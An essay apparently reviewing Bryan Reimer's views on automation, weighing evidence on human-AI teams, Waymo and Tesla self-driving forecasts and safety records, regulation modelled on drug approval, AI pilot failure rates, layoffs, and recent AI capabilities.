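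Bainbridge suggested that operators could keep their skills by taking manual control for a short period in every shift. The Polish doctors were already doing almost half their colonoscopies without AI. If their results fell because they lost skill, regular practice didn't prevent it.

### Person, AI or both

Reimer told the Automotive Leaders Podcast that human skill combined with machine intelligence would produce "the best bang for the buck". When Jan Griffiths described having a human translator correct an AI's Mandarin, Reimer replied that a better result might be worth paying 10% more for.

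*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of whether people and AI get better results together, though it is now somewhat dated. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Combining people and AI worked better for tasks that involved creating something than for decisions, but few of the experiments covered creative tasks.

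Suppose an AI gets 80 out of 100 cases right. A person who reviews all 100 and corrects half of the 20 errors adds 10 right answers. If the same person wrongly overrules one in eight of the AI's 80 right answers, they lose 10, so the review brings no net gain. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake, so good judgement about when to overrule the AI becomes more important.

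In some fields, AI alone now performs far better than people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. These figures don't include physicians using AI, so they don't show whether a team would have done better than either. The older experiments found that adding a person tended to make the result worse when AI alone outperformed the person, as it did here.

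People working with a good AI don't necessarily perform well, either. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the result supports Reimer's distinction between a capable tool and a useful one, because the chatbots could usually identify a relevant condition alone but didn't help people do so.

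The evidence supports assistance most strongly where the person knows something the AI doesn't, or where the AI checks the person's work. Where AI is clearly better at the whole task, accuracy alone doesn't justify leaving the decision to a person. Bainbridge asked how an operator could judge a computer's decisions if the designers had introduced it because human judgement wasn't good enough. She still expected people to stay involved, partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without them.

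## Forecasts of full self-driving and of AI replacing workers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, now gives more than half a million rides a week in driverless cars, so some people will evidently accept a high-risk system without a person in control. Reimer was forecasting the progress of such cars before Waymo opened its service to the public. His forecasts bear on whether a car can drive itself anywhere, whether driverless services can work in limited areas, and whether anybody can make money from them.

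| When | Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 2019 | No fully self-driving system within a few years | Right about cars that drive anywhere, wrong if it covers driverless taxis |
| January 2021 | Decades before people can buy a truly self-driving car | True so far, but too early to judge |
| Late 2025 | Automated driving is no closer to a sustainable business than a year earlier | Unclear without Waymo's accounts |
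| November 2025 | People will drive the vast majority of miles for the foreseeable future | Holds |
| November 2025 | Automation will win, but it may take a century or more | Looks too cautious |

### Cars that drive anywhere

In his Forbes column on Elon Musk's promises, quoted by MIT News, Reimer expected cars to keep "drivers as a backup to the automation". He was right about the cars people can buy. The systems widely on sale are still Level 2, and Level 5 vehicles don't exist, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

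In the spring of 2025, Musk told investors that millions of Teslas would be driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026, as Futurism reported. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin that June, with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides there without one. But in February it was still telling California regulators that its cars needed human drivers, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). By June, Musk had been missing his predictions for about a decade, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026).

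In 2021, Reimer forecast that people would wait decades to be able to buy a self-driving car. Fewer than six years have passed, which is too soon to confirm the forecast, although an early arrival could already have disproved it. The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics records that he also doubted Tesla's cars could manage genuine self-driving in complex surroundings in the near future, because they lacked lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla's driverless rides in Austin are weak evidence against that view, since they cover only one city.

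### Driverless taxis in some cities

The Forbes column looks worse if "fully self-driving" includes a taxi that works in only one city. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, probably less than two years after Reimer wrote the column. Other specialists were cautious too. The median forecast for driverless taxis at a 2014 research conference was 2030, according to the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation.

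Waymo also took a different route from the one Reimer described, in which driver assistance would lead gradually to driverless cars. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so, but its service shows that driver assistance wasn't a necessary step.

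Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026). Reimer, interviewed for the same Fortune article, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so its older miles may be weak evidence about the current version.

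IIHS reached a similar result independently, using crashes from 2021 to 2024, though it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and bumps too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% lower. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

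Crash rates leave out dangerous mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, 2026. In another incident, a car tried to get around police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, though its cars still run on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

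The suspension supports Reimer's view that driving anywhere is much harder than driving in chosen places, but it doesn't make his forecast of a "century or more" plausible. Waymo drove roughly 220 million miles in the 18 months to June 2026, or about 150 million a year, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year. Driverless mileage would have to double 13 or 14 times to make up half of that. This would take about 27 years if mileage doubled every two years, and a century only if each doubling took more than seven years.

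Growth could slow, since the remaining roads are harder and people keep cars for 20 years or more. Reimer also said he hoped the change would take less than a century. His more modest forecast about the vast majority of miles is very likely to prove right. In the places and years that IIHS studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every driverless mile Waymo drove.

### Costs, investors and slow institutions

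It is harder to tell whether Waymo is a sustainable business. The November recalls covered 4,488 cars, so half a million weekly rides works out at about 16 per car per day. That is a lot for a taxi, but Waymo's owner, Alphabet, doesn't publish Waymo's profit separately. Reimer may have been right that automated driving was no closer to being a sustainable business, and the growth in rides since then doesn't refute that.

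His main reason for doubt is that "driverless is not human less", as he told the Automotive Leaders Podcast. Waymo employs people in the United States and abroad to help cars that get stuck, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). Reimer also thinks maintaining an AI system probably costs more than building it. A carmaker has to keep software safe for as long as people drive the car, but companies tend to budget for the launch.

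Driverless taxis could still be profitable despite these costs. If one remote worker can look after 20 cars, the wages per car are about a twentieth of a driver's. Swiss researchers estimated in 2018 that automation could cut the cost of running urban taxis by 85%, as the Reason Foundation notes. Reimer's point about upkeep is a good reason to distrust that forecast until a company shows its accounts.

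He says investors reward a company for having an automation plan before anyone knows whether customers want the product. That would help to explain why companies promise so much more than their cars can do. Tesla's shares rose more than 6% after Musk's 2025 promises, despite very poor earnings, but this may not be an example, because Futurism attributed the rise to Musk's hint that he would spend less time working for the government.

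Reimer's broader explanation is that people and governments can't keep up with technology. Jan Griffiths said the book calls this "Austin's law", a name that isn't in general use. According to the Technology Liberation Front (2018), Larry Downes proposed a very similar law in 2009, which says that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Writers on regulation call the resulting gap the pacing problem. chiefmartec's *Martec’s Law* applies the idea to companies, where existing habits and incentives slow people down.

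The law describes the lack of a national framework for automated cars well, but it doesn't explain what happened on the freeways. California acted within a week of the incident near Burlingame in which three Waymo cars entered a construction closure, while the cars had taken longer to improve. Similar incidents had led to restrictions in May, and Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the company made changes and resumed freeway rides from late July.

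### Approving cars like drugs

Reimer proposes combining agreed guardrails for road testing with his drug-approval model, in which companies release cars on good evidence and correct them later. He thinks the law would have to change so that a company that made a reasonable decision on good evidence wouldn't face the same blame as a careless one.

The United States already has much of the second half of this process. For example, Waymo finished updating its cars two weeks before it filed its other November recall, which concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The first half is weaker, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and IIHS considers the current data too poor for monitoring a large expansion.

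A drug trial can't simply be copied, though. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes an estimate that proving safety by test driving could take hundreds of millions or even billions of miles. Much of the evidence can therefore come only after release.

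Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, but a pedestrian has no say in whether a driverless car comes down the street. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, object that current ideas of safety allow companies to test risky systems on "trusting and unsuspecting people". A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas every major software update could change how a car behaves.

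Correcting a problem later may also fail. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said the fix was in place, and in November 2026 the federal regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Reimer's model would be safer if a company had to show that a fix worked before resuming the activity that caused the problem, as California now requires of Waymo on freeways.

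Slotkin, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, and the Reason Foundation both argue that waiting for perfect self-driving cars means accepting deaths that good ones would prevent. Reimer's comparison with drugs supports this argument, but he told Fortune that if driverless services expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". In 2020, the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *Can a New Algorithm Make Self-Driving Cars Safer?* had already reported him saying that being safer than human drivers wasn't enough.

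Taken literally, one order of magnitude means a tenfold improvement. By its own figures, Waymo has about 5 serious crashes and 18 injury crashes for every 100 of each that human drivers have over the same distance, so it would meet that standard for serious crashes but not for injury crashes. A regulator who kept the cars off the road until the 18 fell to 10 would be accepting the human drivers' 100 in the meantime. Reimer may mean that the public will insist on a higher standard, which is plausible, but using that standard as a rule for approval would undermine his own remedy.

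### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

Reimer also applies his scepticism about automation to business. He advises companies to start with small, narrow pilots, and cites "some MIT research" suggesting that up to 95% of AI pilots fail. The figure evidently comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025). They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

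The 95% figure applies to AI tools built for a company's specific work. About 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into full use. By those figures, the failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was 75%. General-purpose chatbots did far better, with about 50% of organisations piloting them and 40% putting them into use.

The report's definition of success was also demanding. It required a measurable effect on performance or profit, so a tool that saved time nobody recorded could count as a failure. The sample wasn't representative, and NANDA develops technology for AI agents, the kind of product the report recommended. Reimer's advice to start small is still sensible, but the 95% figure, which describes the tools of early 2025, is poor evidence for it.

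### Layoffs and jobs that never appear

In the same interview, Reimer called AI "a great excuse" for layoffs and suggested that it made Amazon's announcement of 30,000 job cuts easier to accept. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Because the count relies on companies' own explanations, we can't tell from it how many used AI as an excuse, but it suggests that layoffs openly attributed to AI are still a small part of the total.

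AI may be reducing employment through less hiring rather than through layoffs. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people employers never hired. The researchers name AI only as a possible cause, and the pre-pandemic trend may have been a poor predictor of later employment.

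Reimer expects AI to change the nature of work instead of eliminating it. Goldman's estimates partly fit that view. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology, while construction linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. But the people who lose work can't always take the new jobs. A graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, and a taxi driver in Phoenix gains nothing from a new Waymo remote support job overseas.

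### When AI does the whole task

Reimer's case for keeping people involved depends on what AI can do alone. In November 2025 he said that it "really only automates the basics right now", meaning problems with fairly clear answers. He expected that to change, and it soon did. A year later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that AI generated the main ideas and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them.

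In cybersecurity, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even with these advantages, the task went beyond automating the basics.

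In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reports a different result from giving six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82% against that standard when people graded the work, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. But in research tasks the models tended to stick with their first attempts and were weak at picking out the key findings. They also ranked their own work above better work by people, which makes them poor replacements for a human reviewer.

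Reimer's distinction between clear answers and "gray areas" still holds to some extent. A mathematical proof or a break-in either works or doesn't, but somebody has to judge whether a research report has found what matters. However, tasks with clear answers now include some of the hardest that people do. The distinction is less reassuring about employment, because if one reviewer can handle drafts that five people used to write, an employer may need only one of those five people, even if AI never learns to do the reviewing.
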